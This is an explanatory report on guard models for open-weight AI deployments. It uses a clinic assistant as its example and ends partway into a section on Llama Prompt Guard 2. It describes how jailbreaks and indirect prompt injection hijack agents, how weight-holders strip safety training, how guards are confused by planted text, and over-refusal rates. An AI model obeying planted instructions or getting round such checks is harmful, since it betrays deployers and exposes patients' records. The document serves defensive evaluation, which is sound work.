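# Guard models for honestly run AI deployments: protection against jailbreaking users and prompt injection

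## Who runs the model, who attacks it, and when a guard helps

A guard model is an AI model, usually a small one, that labels text or actions as acceptable or not, so that the software around it can block, flag or log them. It runs alongside a larger model that does the main task. Several companies, including Alibaba (Qwen3Guard), IBM (Granite Guardian) and NVIDIA (NemoGuard), publish guards that anyone can download. The deployer, the person or organisation that runs an AI model and offers it to users, decides whether to install one.

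A guard is an ordinary program that whoever administers the computer it runs on can delete, so it offers no protection against the person running the model. It can help a good deal when that person is honest and the attack comes from somebody else.

Suppose a clinic wants an assistant that answers patients' questions, books appointments and sorts incoming mail. It picks an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download, run and modify. Privacy is one reason to choose such a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research by more than 100 experts, notes that people who run an open-weight model themselves keep control of sensitive data and need not send it to another company's servers. The clinic runs the model on its own server, and patients reach the assistant through a web page. Because the assistant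 can open mail, look up records and send replies, it is an agent, an AI system that takes actions through tools. Each action starts as a tool call, a structured request to run a function, such as "send this message to this address".

### Attacks and how to count them

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get a model to do something its developer or deployer has prohibited. For example, a patient might try to persuade the assistant to draft a false sick note. Prompt injection means placing instructions in material the model processes to make it act against the wishes of its deployer or user. The injection is direct when the user supplies the material, such as a patient uploading a form with text meant to override the clinic's rule that patients see only their own records. It is indirect when a third party plants the instructions in a document, web page or tool result. For example, a stranger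 might email the clinic and include a request for a list of patients, written for the assistant rather than the receptionist.

The stranger needs no account with the clinic and no access to its machines. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 essay by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this can work by comparing it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a website form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that it never treats one as the other. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the clinic's instructions and the stranger's email as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly.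 He calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that someone with fewer privileges can induce to use its privileges on their behalf.

It is hard to say how often this happens in practice. In August, OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation for software security, published a list of risks to language-model applications in which security practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running. Yet recorded incidents alone would not have put it in the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP argues that few clean examples reach a public database because security teams fight injection hard. That may be right, but the count would also be low if the attack were rarer than practitioners fear. For the clinic, the main reason to take injection seriously is what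 a hijacked assistant could do with the mailbox and the records.

Researchers use several measures to describe a guard's performance. Suppose the clinic receives 100 malicious messages and 10,000 harmless ones in a year. Recall is the share of malicious messages that the guard flags, so if it flags 80, recall is 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags, so if it flags 200, the rate is 2%. The attack success rate measures the whole system. It is the share of malicious messages that get the attacker what they wanted, so if five of the 100 do, the rate is 5%.

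Recall and attack success rate can lie far apart, because the model and the limits on its tools also stand in the attacker's way. Roughly,

attack success rate = (1 − recall) × (share of missed attacks that the model acts on) × (share of those actions that the rest of the system lets through).

At the clinic, the guard misses 20 out of 100 attacks. The model perhaps acts on ten of those, and the mail server blocks half of the resulting requests because it sends only to addresses already on file, so five attacks succeed. If the same guard protected a model that followed every instruction it met and could use the mailbox without restriction, all 20 would succeed.

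The number of tries also matters. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers with ten tries still succeeded about half the time against major models from 2024 and 2025, although the rate had been falling. If every try had the same independent chance *p* of success, then 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup> = 0.5, so *p* would be only about 7%. Real attackers learn from failure, so the first try probably succeeds less often than that and the tenth more often. The ten-try success rate is a poor estimate of the clinic's risk today, because stronger models have since replaced the ones tested and the update defines prompt injection broadly enough to include jailbreaks. It still shows how a persistent attacker can succeed despite a low success rate per try.

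### Three positions for the attacker

The same model can face an attacker in any of three positions, and the value of a guard differs sharply between them.

| Case | Who runs the model | Who attacks | At the clinic | What a guard can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile weight-holder | The attacker | The person running it | Someone downloads the model the clinic uses and runs it at home | Nothing, because the attacker leaves it out |
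| Hostile user | An honest deployer | A user | A patient tries to jailbreak the assistant | Screen each request and reply |
| Planted instructions | An honest deployer, for honest users | A third party | A stranger's email tells the assistant to send out records | Screen the mail, and the tool calls that follow |

A guard constrains an attacker only when the attacker's text must pass through software that the attacker does not control and that acts on the guard's verdict. When a patient types into the clinic's web page, the clinic's server sends the words to the guard and passes them to the model only if the guard does not flag them. The patient cannot skip this step, because the model, the guard and the code connecting them all run on a machine the patient can't log in to. Someone who runs the same model at home writes their own connecting code and has no reason to include a guard. The patient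 may still get something past the clinic's guard, especially after adapting to it.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that external filters can be "very valuable" to release alongside open-weight models but are "trivial" for anyone with access to the model to disable. For that reason, they leave output filters out of their list of research problems specific to open weights, though they still call the companion guards from Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA meaningful contributions to the safety of open models. Such guards are valuable to people like the clinic's managers, who download a model in good faith and want help running it safely, even though a hostile person who holds the weights can easily disable them.

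An attacker who holds the weights also meets little resistance from the model itself. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but further training can undo this, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that people have retrained specifically to drop their safeguards. Even if removing a model's safeguards takes thousands of training steps, an attacker may need only minutes and tens of dollars to do it. Casper and colleagues also read the technical reports for ten widely downloaded model families from 2025 and found no mention of training the models to resist tampering. Among the developers of these families, only OpenAI had published tests of what an attacker could achieve by retraining its models, in this case gpt-oss.

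The 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues takes much the same view of removable safeguards. Malicious actors can retrain an open-weight model for harmful purposes, undo its safety training, or remove the code that prevents harmful use, and developers cannot recall weights after release. The report adds that many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to do any of this. A guard that is on by default will therefore probably stay on for most people, but it will not stop a determined minority. Defences in the weights are more promising against that minority, and the report cites evidence that removing harmful material from the training data resists malicious retraining ten times better than defences added afterwards.

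The clinic's patients have far less access to the model than someone with the weights. Bengio and colleagues describe a scale of access to AI models, from fully closed to fully open. Patients have hosted access, which is near the closed end and means they can use the model only through a particular application. The model is open to the clinic, but patients can only type into a text box, as they would with a commercial chatbot. *SRD-GUARD* (2026), which proposes a guard that rewrites and scores users' requests, assumes an attacker with this kind of access, who works only through the public interface and cannot see the model's parameters, hidden instructions or safety mechanisms. The guard sits between the user and the model and doesn't need access to the model's internals, so a deployer can add it without retraining anything.

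Part of that assumption fits the clinic badly, because a patient who cannot open the clinic's copy of the model can download an identical one, if the clinic has not modified it, and practise attacks on that. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may use open-weight models to look for weaknesses in similar closed ones, whereas the patient can practise on the same model. Companies that sell access to closed models commonly run their own classifiers and enforce rules on use, but nobody does that centrally for a model that thousands of organisations have downloaded. The clinic has to supply this protection itself, so a free guard is worth more to it than to a customer of such a company.

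An attacker who plants instructions has even less access. A stranger who emails them to an assistant, for example, may never see what it does with them. Everyone who controls or uses the software wants the guard to work. *WARD* (2026) describes a guard for this situation, built for agents that browse the web. The guard examines both a page's code and a screenshot, and reports whether the page contains an injection, where it is and what the attacker seems to want.

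An attacker who does not control the software cannot switch off or avoid such a guard, but may still influence its verdict. The guard reads the attacker's text, and a guard built on a language model can be as easy to confuse as the model it protects. To prepare for this, *WARD* added text directed at the guard to 10,500 malicious examples and trained the guard to treat that text as a sign of attack instead of obeying it.

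The three cases describe positions, and people can move between them. A patient who gives up attacking the model through the chat page and emails instructions to the clinic instead has become a third party planting instructions, and a guard that covers only the chat page doesn't check the email. An employee with the server's administrator password is in the same position as a hostile weight-holder, even if the clinic as an organisation is honest. When deciding where to put guards, the clinic does better to list the routes by which text reaches the model, and who can alter the software on each route, than to list the kinds of people it distrusts.

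### Software on the user's own computer

Suppose the clinic now offers an app that runs the model and its guard on patients' own laptops, so that their questions never leave the device. The deployer is still honest, but the patient now controls the software. A patient who wants to jailbreak the model can delete the guard or run the model outside the app. This hostile user is now a hostile weight-holder, so the clinic should not count on the guard at all to prevent jailbreaks.

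A guard on the patient's laptop can be useless against jailbreaks by the patient, who can remove it, and still protect the patient from prompt injection. If the app reads the patient's mail and a stranger plants instructions in a message, the stranger has no more control over the laptop than over the clinic's server. The patient could remove the guard but, as the intended victim, has no reason to. People can also turn off spam filters and antivirus software, but they mostly leave them on because these programs protect them.

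A guard on a patient's laptop has some practical weaknesses. Filters use extra computing power, as Bengio and colleagues note, and on an old laptop a patient may disable the guard to make the app faster. False alarms tempt people to do the same. Developers of open-weight models cannot make users install updates, and the clinic likewise could not make users update a guard on machines it does not manage. If an agent has permission to change any file on the laptop, a planted instruction that gets through once could lead it to alter the guard, so the app should keep the guard's files out of the agent's reach.

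The clinic can also keep the records and the appointment book on its own server while the model runs on the patient's laptop. Every request for a record then has to go through software that the clinic controls, and the server can check it even if the patient has deleted the guard from the laptop. A jailbroken copy of the model might still write a false sick note, but it could not fetch another patient's file unless the server allowed the request.

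### When the attacker could download an unguarded model instead

The most common doubt about guards on open models is about hostile users. If a patient can download a model with no safeguards, it seems pointless for the clinic to stop that patient from jailbreaking its assistant. How justified this doubt is depends on what the patient wants.

A downloaded model has what it learned in training, but it has no access to the clinic's records, email account or appointment book. A jailbreak aimed at any of these has to go through the clinic's own system, and the existence of unguarded models elsewhere makes it neither easier nor less harmful. Such a jailbreak could also harm other patients, because a misled assistant could cancel their appointments or send them false messages in the clinic's name. An unguarded model elsewhere could write the same messages, but it could not send them from an account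 that patients trust.

The clinic also faces its own legal risk. If its assistant gives a patient dangerous advice, a regulator or court will ask what the clinic did to prevent it, and is unlikely to accept the defence that the patient could have found similar advice elsewhere. A guard, along with logs of what it flagged, gives the clinic some evidence that it took care. How much that evidence helps will vary with the country and the harm. The law around open models is also unsettled, and Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear who should be held responsible for harm when someone has modified an open-weight model.

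The doubt is strongest for general information. If the guard blocks dangerous instructions that the model learned in training, a patient with some technical skill can still get them at home from an unguarded copy of the same model. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as the extent to which releasing a model raises risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. The clinic can similarly ask how much its guard reduces total harm, and for information that patients can get from a downloaded model, the answer is often very little. Casper and colleagues add that researchers do not yet know how much extra risk open-weight models pose compared with closed ones, so nobody can reliably estimate how much risk the models already released have added.

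A guard still adds a little protection, because not everyone who asks for harmful material is determined to get it. Websites that host models can take down the harmful ones, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, even though the files survive elsewhere. A guard on a public chat page hinders the same kind of user in a similar way. Other people who trigger a guard are not attackers. A distressed patient who asks the assistant about overdoses is not going to set up a language model at home after a refusal, and a guard that routes the conversation to a nurse may help them. The 2026 report rates content filters as very effective at reducing both accidental harm and misuse, but notes that some attacks get past them.

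Bengio and colleagues also warn that small increases in marginal risk, each acceptable alone, can add up over successive releases. This argument applies only partly to deployers who each drop their guards because everyone else has. Thousands of unguarded public assistants would save casual askers the trouble of finding and running a model, but a determined person would learn nothing new from them. A clinic with limited time to set up its guard therefore gains most from protecting its own records and tools and blocking material that could hurt the patients who use the service. It gains least from trying to suppress general knowledge that any unguarded copy of its model will supply.

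## Guard models that screen users' requests and the model's replies

A content guard is a guard model that looks for harmful subject matter in requests and replies. The clinic can run one on a patient's message before the assistant answers it, and on the answer before the patient reads it. Each check uses information that the other lacks.

### One request, two checks

Suppose a patient asks how many painkillers it is safe to take in a day. If the guard labels the message unsafe, the clinic's server shows a fixed reply, perhaps with a helpline number, without running the main model. Otherwise the main model drafts an answer, the server sends the question and the draft to the guard, and the patient sees the draft only if the guard labels it safe. The testing company Artificial Analysis notes in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* that a guard can score both the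 request and the reply in a single call.

The input check can block a jailbreak before it reaches the main model, which also saves the cost of running that model. But the check has to predict the reply from the request alone. The question about painkillers could come from someone with a bad back or someone planning an overdose, and the main model might answer either of them well or badly.

The output check examines the model's actual reply, and Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026) point out in *HaloGuard 2.0* that some harm appears only there, either because a jailbreak got past the input check or because the model answered a harmless request with dangerous detail. But an output check that reads only the reply misses the context of the question. A list of maximum doses is ordinary medical information in most conversations, though alarming after a message about wanting to die, so the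 clinic should send the guard both the user's message and the reply.

In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) used Jev, a model that returns a probability for a yes-or-no judgement. They scored requests for harmfulness and then scored the replies on their own. The question "What is suicide?" scored 0.59, so an input check that blocks scores of 0.5 or higher would have stopped it. The reply scored 0.03, so an output check would have allowed it. Output checks also make mistakes. A question about choking an opponent in judo scored 0.88 and the reply 0.80, so either check would have blocked a legitimate answer.

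People also disagree more about whether a request is safe than about whether a reply is. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes Alibaba's guard models, compares several public test sets and finds their labels less consistent for requests than for replies. Qwen Team suspects that some test-makers label a borderline request safe because they trust the model to answer it sensibly, while others would rather block it.

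### Checking a reply while the model writes it

Chat applications usually show a reply as the model produces it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the guard checks only finished replies, the clinic must either make patients wait for the full reply or show them unchecked text.

Qwen3Guard comes in two versions, each in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The generative version reads a complete request or reply and writes out a verdict. The streaming version gives a verdict after every token. It is built on an ordinary language model, which turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state **h**, and would normally use that list to predict the next token. Qwen Team attached small classifiers to the last layer. One of them judges the patient's message once, at its end, and another judges the reply at each token by computing

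risk = softmax(W · LayerNorm(V · **h**)).

V and W are tables of numbers learned in training, LayerNorm rescales the values, and softmax turns them into probabilities for the three levels, safe, controversial and unsafe, that add up to 1. Because the guard reuses its computations for earlier tokens, its running time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the reply. The generative version would have to reprocess all the text each time a new chunk arrived. The software flags a reply only when the guard rates two tokens in a row as controversial or unsafe.

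The middle level is for content whose harmfulness depends on the setting. A deployer can treat it as unsafe, which Qwen Team calls strict mode, or as safe, which it calls loose mode. The clinic might cut off unsafe replies at once and only log controversial ones for a nurse to read. Qwen Team created the label by training a stricter and a more lenient model on different mixtures of safe and unsafe examples, then marking as controversial whatever the two disagreed about. The clinic therefore should not treat the label as a measure of how dangerous a reply is.

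Training a streaming guard also requires knowing where in a reply the harm begins, but most datasets only label the reply as a whole. Qwen Team located that point by cutting each harmful reply off after each token in turn and having several language models continue it. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, the token became a candidate. Language models sometimes continue harmless openings in harmful ways, so a large model then judged the cut-off text without a continuation. The first token flagged by both checks, and every token after it, got the label of the whole reply.

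To test how quickly the guard reacts, human annotators marked the first harmful sentence in 813 replies. In nearly 86% of them, the first token the guard flagged was in that sentence. The guard did less well on 569 examples that included the model's "thinking", the reasoning some models write before they answer, catching the harmful content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases. That is a minor problem if the application hides the thinking from patients. It is a serious one if patients can see the thinking, because 128 tokens is most of a paragraph and a dangerous dose takes up only a few words. Overall, the streaming version scored about two points below the generative one on Qwen Team's tests.

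Even when the guard flags the right sentence, the patient may already have read half of it. The clinic can prevent this by holding back some text until the guard has passed it, and Artificial Analysis notes that output checks may require such buffering. Lenin and colleagues report that HaloGuard 2.0, another open guard that scores every token, needs only 0.37 milliseconds of computing time per token on one data-centre processor handling 64 replies at once. The delay a patient notices would therefore depend mostly on how much text the clinic holds back.

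### Guards trained on fixed categories of harm

Most open content guards learned a list of harm categories from labelled examples. The generative Qwen3Guard has eight, including violence, sexual content, personal information, and suicide and self-harm, plus a ninth for jailbreaks that applies only to requests. Its input contains, in order, the task, the definitions of the risk levels, the list of categories, the conversation, and instructions on how to format the answer. For a request, the guard writes one line with the risk level and one with the category. For a reply, it adds a third line indicating whether the assistant refused.

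Meta's Llama Guard works similarly. Version 4, which has 12 billion parameters, outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and adds a code for one or more of 14 categories, according to *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026). The clinic's software needs only the first word to decide whether to block a message, but it can use the category to decide what to do next. For example, it should probably send a message about self-harm to a nurse, but not a message about fraud.

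Other AI models produced and labelled much of Qwen3Guard's training data. Qwen Team collected over 1.19 million examples, about 41% of them requests and the rest replies. Language models generated many of the requests from seed examples and keywords. To stop the guard from reacting to superficial features, the team paired harmful requests with harmless ones that had the same structure, such as questions about how to make a bomb and how to make a cake. Models trained to be safe seldom write harmful replies, so the team got those replies from models without such training. Several Qwen models then voted on the labels, and the team checked the votes against a small set that people had labelled by hand. A guard trained this way learns to label as those models do, including any mistakes they share.

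#### From token probabilities to a score

A verdict in words hides how close the decision was. Google's ShieldGemma instead answers a yes-or-no question about whether a text breaks a rule, and the software turns that answer into a number. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, give the calculation for a newer guard that also answers yes or no. Before a language model picks a token, it computes a raw value *z* for each one in its vocabulary. The software ignores all of them except "yes" and "no", and computes

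s = e<sup>z(yes)</sup> / (e<sup>z(yes)</sup> + e<sup>z(no)</sup>).

If the two values are equal, s is 0.5. If "yes" is ahead by 2, s is about 0.88. The software raises an alarm when s exceeds a threshold, commonly 0.5, which the deployer can change without retraining the guard. The same method works for a guard that outputs "safe" or "unsafe", provided the software can read the model's token probabilities. Some guards produce several scores. DuoGuard, a small guard with half a billion parameters, produces one for each of 12 categories and classifies a text as unsafe if any score exceeds 0.5.

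#### Whose idea of harm?

The weakness of fixed categories is that the deployer may draw the line elsewhere. Qwen Team's own results show how much this matters. They use the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that really are harmful:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

On requests from ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a chatbot, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored 82.8 in loose mode and 68.9 in strict mode. On another set, Aegis, it scored 76.0 in loose mode and 91.4 in strict mode. The better mode differed because the makers of the two sets had different definitions of a harmful request.

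Qwen Team reports that Qwen3Guard averages 90.0 over seven English request sets, but this figure uses whichever mode scored better on each set. A clinic has to choose one mode for its patients, and with either mode fixed, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, an older guard. The choice of mode hardly matters for replies. Strict mode alone averages 83.6 on the English reply sets, well above the 79.9 of WildGuard, the best older guard on those sets. In English, Qwen3Guard's advantage over older guards is therefore much clearer for checking replies than for checking requests.

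ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite Guardian are only partly fixed-category guards. ShieldGemma has four advertised categories but also accepts a guideline written by the deployer, and Granite Guardian accepts the deployer's own criteria for what to flag. Artificial Analysis therefore tested both as guards that take a policy.

### Guards that read the deployer's own policy

The clinic may want its assistant to explain a medicine's leaflet but never tell a patient to change a prescribed dose. None of Qwen3Guard's categories covers this rule. The clinic could train its own classifier, but it would first have to collect and label thousands of examples, and repeat some of that work whenever the rule changed.

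In October 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* announced a different kind of guard. The two gpt-oss-safeguard models, named 120b and 20b after their approximate sizes in billions of parameters, take a written policy and a piece of content, reason in writing about how the policy applies, and then give a verdict. The clinic could paste in its rule about doses, look at the model's mistakes, and reword the rule the same afternoon. OpenAI had developed the approach for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding a model for verdicts that matched those of human experts.

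OpenAI tested the models by giving them several policies at once and counting an item as correct only if the model labelled it correctly under every policy. The results are in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025):

| Model | Items labelled correctly under all policies |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
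| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% |

These figures understate how often the models judge a single policy correctly. If each item came with five policies and a model judged each one correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all five right only 44% of the time. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so readers can't convert its figures into an error rate for a single policy. The comparisons between models are more informative. The extra training added 11 to 14 points to the open models' scores, and the smaller guard roughly matched gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general model. But OpenAI wrote both the policies and the reference labels, and it trained its guards on its own idea of a correct judgement, which may not carry over to a policy written by a clinic.

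OpenAI cautions that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. The gpt-oss-safeguard models are also slow and expensive to run on all content, and OpenAI itself uses smaller classifiers to choose what its internal tool checks. A clinic that has just launched its assistant doesn't have that many labelled messages, so a guard that reads a written policy suits it better than it would suit a large social network.

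The written reasoning helps the clinic find out why the guard blocked a message, but it isn't a reliable record. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy the guard was supposed to apply.

#### Shieldstral

In August 2026, the French AI company Mistral released Shieldstral, a much smaller policy-reading guard with 3 billion parameters. It runs on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*. Its input consists of a description of the setting and how strict to be, one yes-or-no question (such as whether the text promotes violence), and the text or image to judge. The guard produces the score s from a single token, without written reasoning, which makes it far quicker than gpt-oss-safeguard. However, a clinic with a two-page policy would have to split it into questions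 and run the guard once for each.

Calvi and colleagues trained the guard on pairs in which the text stayed the same and the question changed, so that its answers would depend on the question. A language model rewrote a harmless text so that it broke one rule but not a closely related one. The right answer was then "yes" to a question about the first rule and "no" to a question about the second. This rewriting produced 4.4 million of the about 54 million training examples. On a validation set with categories unlike those in training, a version trained only on public data reached an F1 of 61.1, and adding the rewritten examples raised it to 84.4.

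On the final test of unfamiliar policies, Shieldstral scored 91.3 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which has more than six times as many parameters, scored 94.1. Mistral built this test with the same rewriting method as the training data, though with different language models and a separate list of categories. Real messages and hastily written rules will probably be harder for Shieldstral. Its performance also varies by language. Its F1 was 91.4 for requests in English but only 55.5 for Indonesian, where gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 78.5. A clinic with many Indonesian patients would therefore have good reason to pick the larger guard.

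### Two comparisons on users' requests

Developers tend to publish tests on which their own guards do well. Harsh and colleagues at the AI company Domyn ran 14 open guards on the same 79,331 items and presented the results at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had the highest recall, catching 83.97% of the unsafe items. Two larger guards, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and Llama Guard 4, missed about 75% and two thirds of them, respectively.

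Harsh and colleagues ranked the guards by recall, arguing that a missed harm is worse than a false alarm. Their results tables omit the false positive rate, but readers can calculate it from recall and precision. Qwen3Guard caught about 36,400 of the 43,393 unsafe items. Its precision was 68.79%, so it must have flagged about 53,000 items in all, including some 16,500 (46%) of the 35,938 safe ones. A chart in the paper shows the same rate for Qwen3Guard but higher rates than the tables imply for several other guards, such as about 21% instead of 7% for gpt-oss-safeguard. Because the chart conflicts with the precision and accuracy in the tables, the last column below uses the tables.

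| Guard | Parameters | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 4 billion | 84% | 69% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard (NVIDIA) | 8 billion | 77% | 75% | 31% |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 74% | 73% | 33% |
| Granite Guardian | 8 billion | 69% | 77% | 25% |
| Qwen3Guard, loose | 4 billion | 47% | 89% | 7% |
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 45% | 82% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 33% | 79% | 11% |
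| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 25% | 81% | 7% |

Qwen3Guard appears twice because it ranks first only if items it labels "controversial" count as unsafe. If they count as safe (the loose setting), its recall drops to 46.75%. The loose setting is a fairer comparison with gpt-oss-safeguard, since both then wrongly flag about 7% of safe items. Qwen3Guard still catches nearly twice as many unsafe items, so it is the better guard on this data, though by less than the headline figures of 84% and 25% suggest.

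The data is a poor stand-in for what patients type. All of the safe items and 73% of the unsafe ones come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of naturally occurring text that an automated tool had scored for toxicity. Harsh and colleagues labelled an item unsafe if its score was above 0.5. Raising this threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced the share of unsafe items in the whole test from 91% to 24% and Qwen3Guard's precision from 96.5% to 33.8%, even though the guard had flagged the same items. The toxicity score also averages a text's opening with its continuation, but the comparison tested "only prompts". If the guards were given only the openings, some of the labels depend on text that the guards didn't receive.

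Llama Guard caught over 92% of the items from HarmBench and StrongREJECT, two sets of requests for harmful help, but only 22% of the unsafe items from RealToxicityPrompts. The two request sets make up just 257 of the 79,331 items, so its low overall recall mostly reflects a failure to flag offensive text and is a poor guide to how often it would let through a request for something dangerous.

The result for gpt-oss-safeguard may also depend on the policy it was given. Harsh and colleagues say that they used prompts specific to their harm categories, but they do not print the wording. The 20b model's F1 was 38 in the 14-guard comparison. The same model, set to reason at length, averaged 84.9 on the text tests that Calvi and colleagues ran, and OpenAI measured about 80 and 83 on two public sets. The gap seems more likely to come from a policy that did not match the labels, or a setting that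 left little room for reasoning, than from an inability to recognise harm. The low score may still be a useful warning, because a deployer who writes a careless policy could get a guard that performs just as badly.

Harsh and colleagues also conclude that larger guards are not safer. They found a correlation of 0.21 between size and recall, which is indistinguishable from zero with 14 models. With so few models, they could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the guards also differ in training data and strictness. The clinic can at least conclude that a small guard is not necessarily bad.

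#### The Artificial Analysis benchmark

Artificial Analysis says it did its analysis independently, but it made the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, which has several guards in the test. It gave each guard 7,232 requests from three sources. WildGuardTest supplied 1,699 synthetic and human-written prompts. Another 5,083 came from ToxicChat, where only about 7% of messages are toxic, so a guard has many chances to raise a false alarm. The remaining 450 came from XSTest, which includes 250 harmless prompts with alarming words, to catch guards that react to vocabulary. The main score is the unweighted average of the F1 scores on the three sets. Separate charts show recall and the share of safe content that each guard lets through.

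Artificial Analysis published every instruction it gave to the guards, which is the most useful thing about this benchmark. Its policy for gpt-oss-safeguard lists nine kinds of harm, allows mere mentions of sensitive topics, and works through six examples. The list does not include profanity, so a guard that followed the policy exactly would pass a sentence full of swear words. Harsh and colleagues would count that as a miss, because they treat profanity as one of eight kinds of unsafe content. The two benchmarks can therefore rank the same guard quite differently even if neither contains an error.

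Artificial Analysis advises deployers of clinical tools to look at recall for the harms in their own field rather than an overall average. The clinic can learn little about this from either comparison, because only 173 of the items Harsh and colleagues used concern suicide and self-harm, and neither team tested how well the guards judge replies.

### The same model with and without a guard

A guard's classification score does not measure how many harmful replies the guard prevents, because the main model refuses some requests on its own. Measuring that requires running the same model on the same requests with and without the guard, which two teams have done with open models.

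Cognetti and Krishnamachari tested Jev as an input check for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba. Of 720 requests labeled harmful in the test sets, the model answered 527 (73.2%) on its own and 17 (2.4%) with Jev. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 3 of 250 (1.2%) to 27 of 250 (10.8%). The harmless requests came from XSTest, which is designed to provoke false alarms, so a clinic would probably see a lower rate among its own patients.

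The experiment counted every answer that wasn't a refusal, but an answer to a harmful request can be harmless. One of the researchers read 40 of the unguarded answers and judged 34 harmful. If that proportion held for all 527, roughly 62% of the requests would have received harmful replies, rather than 73%. Even if all 17 answers that got past the guard were harmful, the guard would still have reduced harmful replies by a very large amount.

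Adding an output check helped much less. In a second setup, Jev blocked only the most suspicious requests at the start and reviewed the replies to those in a middle range. The review blocked 13 replies, six of them safe, which cut answered harmful requests from 47 to 40 but raised refusals of harmless ones from 4 to 10. This version of the output check was not given the patient's side of the conversation, so the result is only weak evidence about guards that read the request and the reply together.

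Qwen Team tested its streaming guard on Qwen3-4B, an open chat model, with a set of jailbreak attempts. When the guard flagged a problem in a reply, the software went back to the point before it and had the model try again, up to five times. A larger Qwen model rated 47.5% of the replies safe without the guard and 85.7% with it. When the chat model wrote out its thinking first, 43.8% were rated safe without the guard and 72.0% with it.

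The share of replies left unsafe depends on the judge. WildGuard, the second judge, rated 95.7% of the guarded replies safe in the mode without thinking, which would leave about 4% unsafe instead of 14%. Some of the gain also comes from retrying rather than from detection. Blocking every flagged reply could have stopped more harm, but with more refusals. Qwen Team reports that the quality of the replies also rose, although the same Qwen model judged both quality and safety.

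The clinic could also choose a model that was trained using a guard. Qwen Team also retrained Qwen3-4B with a guard's verdicts as part of the reward. When safety was the only goal, the model learned to refuse nearly everything. When the reward also included helpfulness and a penalty for refusing, the model refused less often than before, and the larger Qwen model rated 86.5% of its replies safe. The original model did about as well with the streaming guard, but in thinking mode the retrained model did better, with 83.4% of replies rated safe against 72.0%. Qwen Team tested the two methods separately, so it is unclear how much a guard would add to a model trained this way.

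## Detectors for instructions hidden in documents and tool results

A content guard judges a sentence by its subject matter, so it passes a harmless request no matter who sent it. For example, if a clinic's receptionist types "Please move Thursday's ten o'clock appointment to Friday" into the clinic's assistant, the assistant should move the appointment, but it should not do so if the same sentence arrives in an email from a stranger, who has no right to change the clinic's diary.

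The danger in the email is that the assistant will obey someone who isn't entitled to instruct it. Unlike harmfulness, which depends mostly on what a text says, authority depends on who wrote the text and what the user asked for, and the text may reveal neither. Catching prompt injection therefore takes an injection detector, a guard model that looks for text meant to override the instructions an AI system was given.

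*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) defines an injection as text in a tool result that is meant to get the agent to do anything other than what the user asked. A line asking people to bring a laptop to a meeting is not an injection, because it addresses a human reader. A clinic's mail is full of such lines, such as patients' requests for repeat prescriptions and suppliers' requests for payment by the end of the month. A detector that flagged every request would flag much of the inbox, while one that flagged only suspicious wording would miss the sentence about the appointment.

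Developers have tried a small classifier trained on examples of attacks, a general language model asked to judge the text, and a probe that reads the main model's internal activations. These designs differ in how well they can detect whether an instruction comes from someone with the authority to give it, and in what the deployer needs access to.

### Llama Prompt Guard 2

Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 is a small classifier that anyone can download. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) presents it as part of an open-source set of protections for agents. Meta uses this set in its own products.

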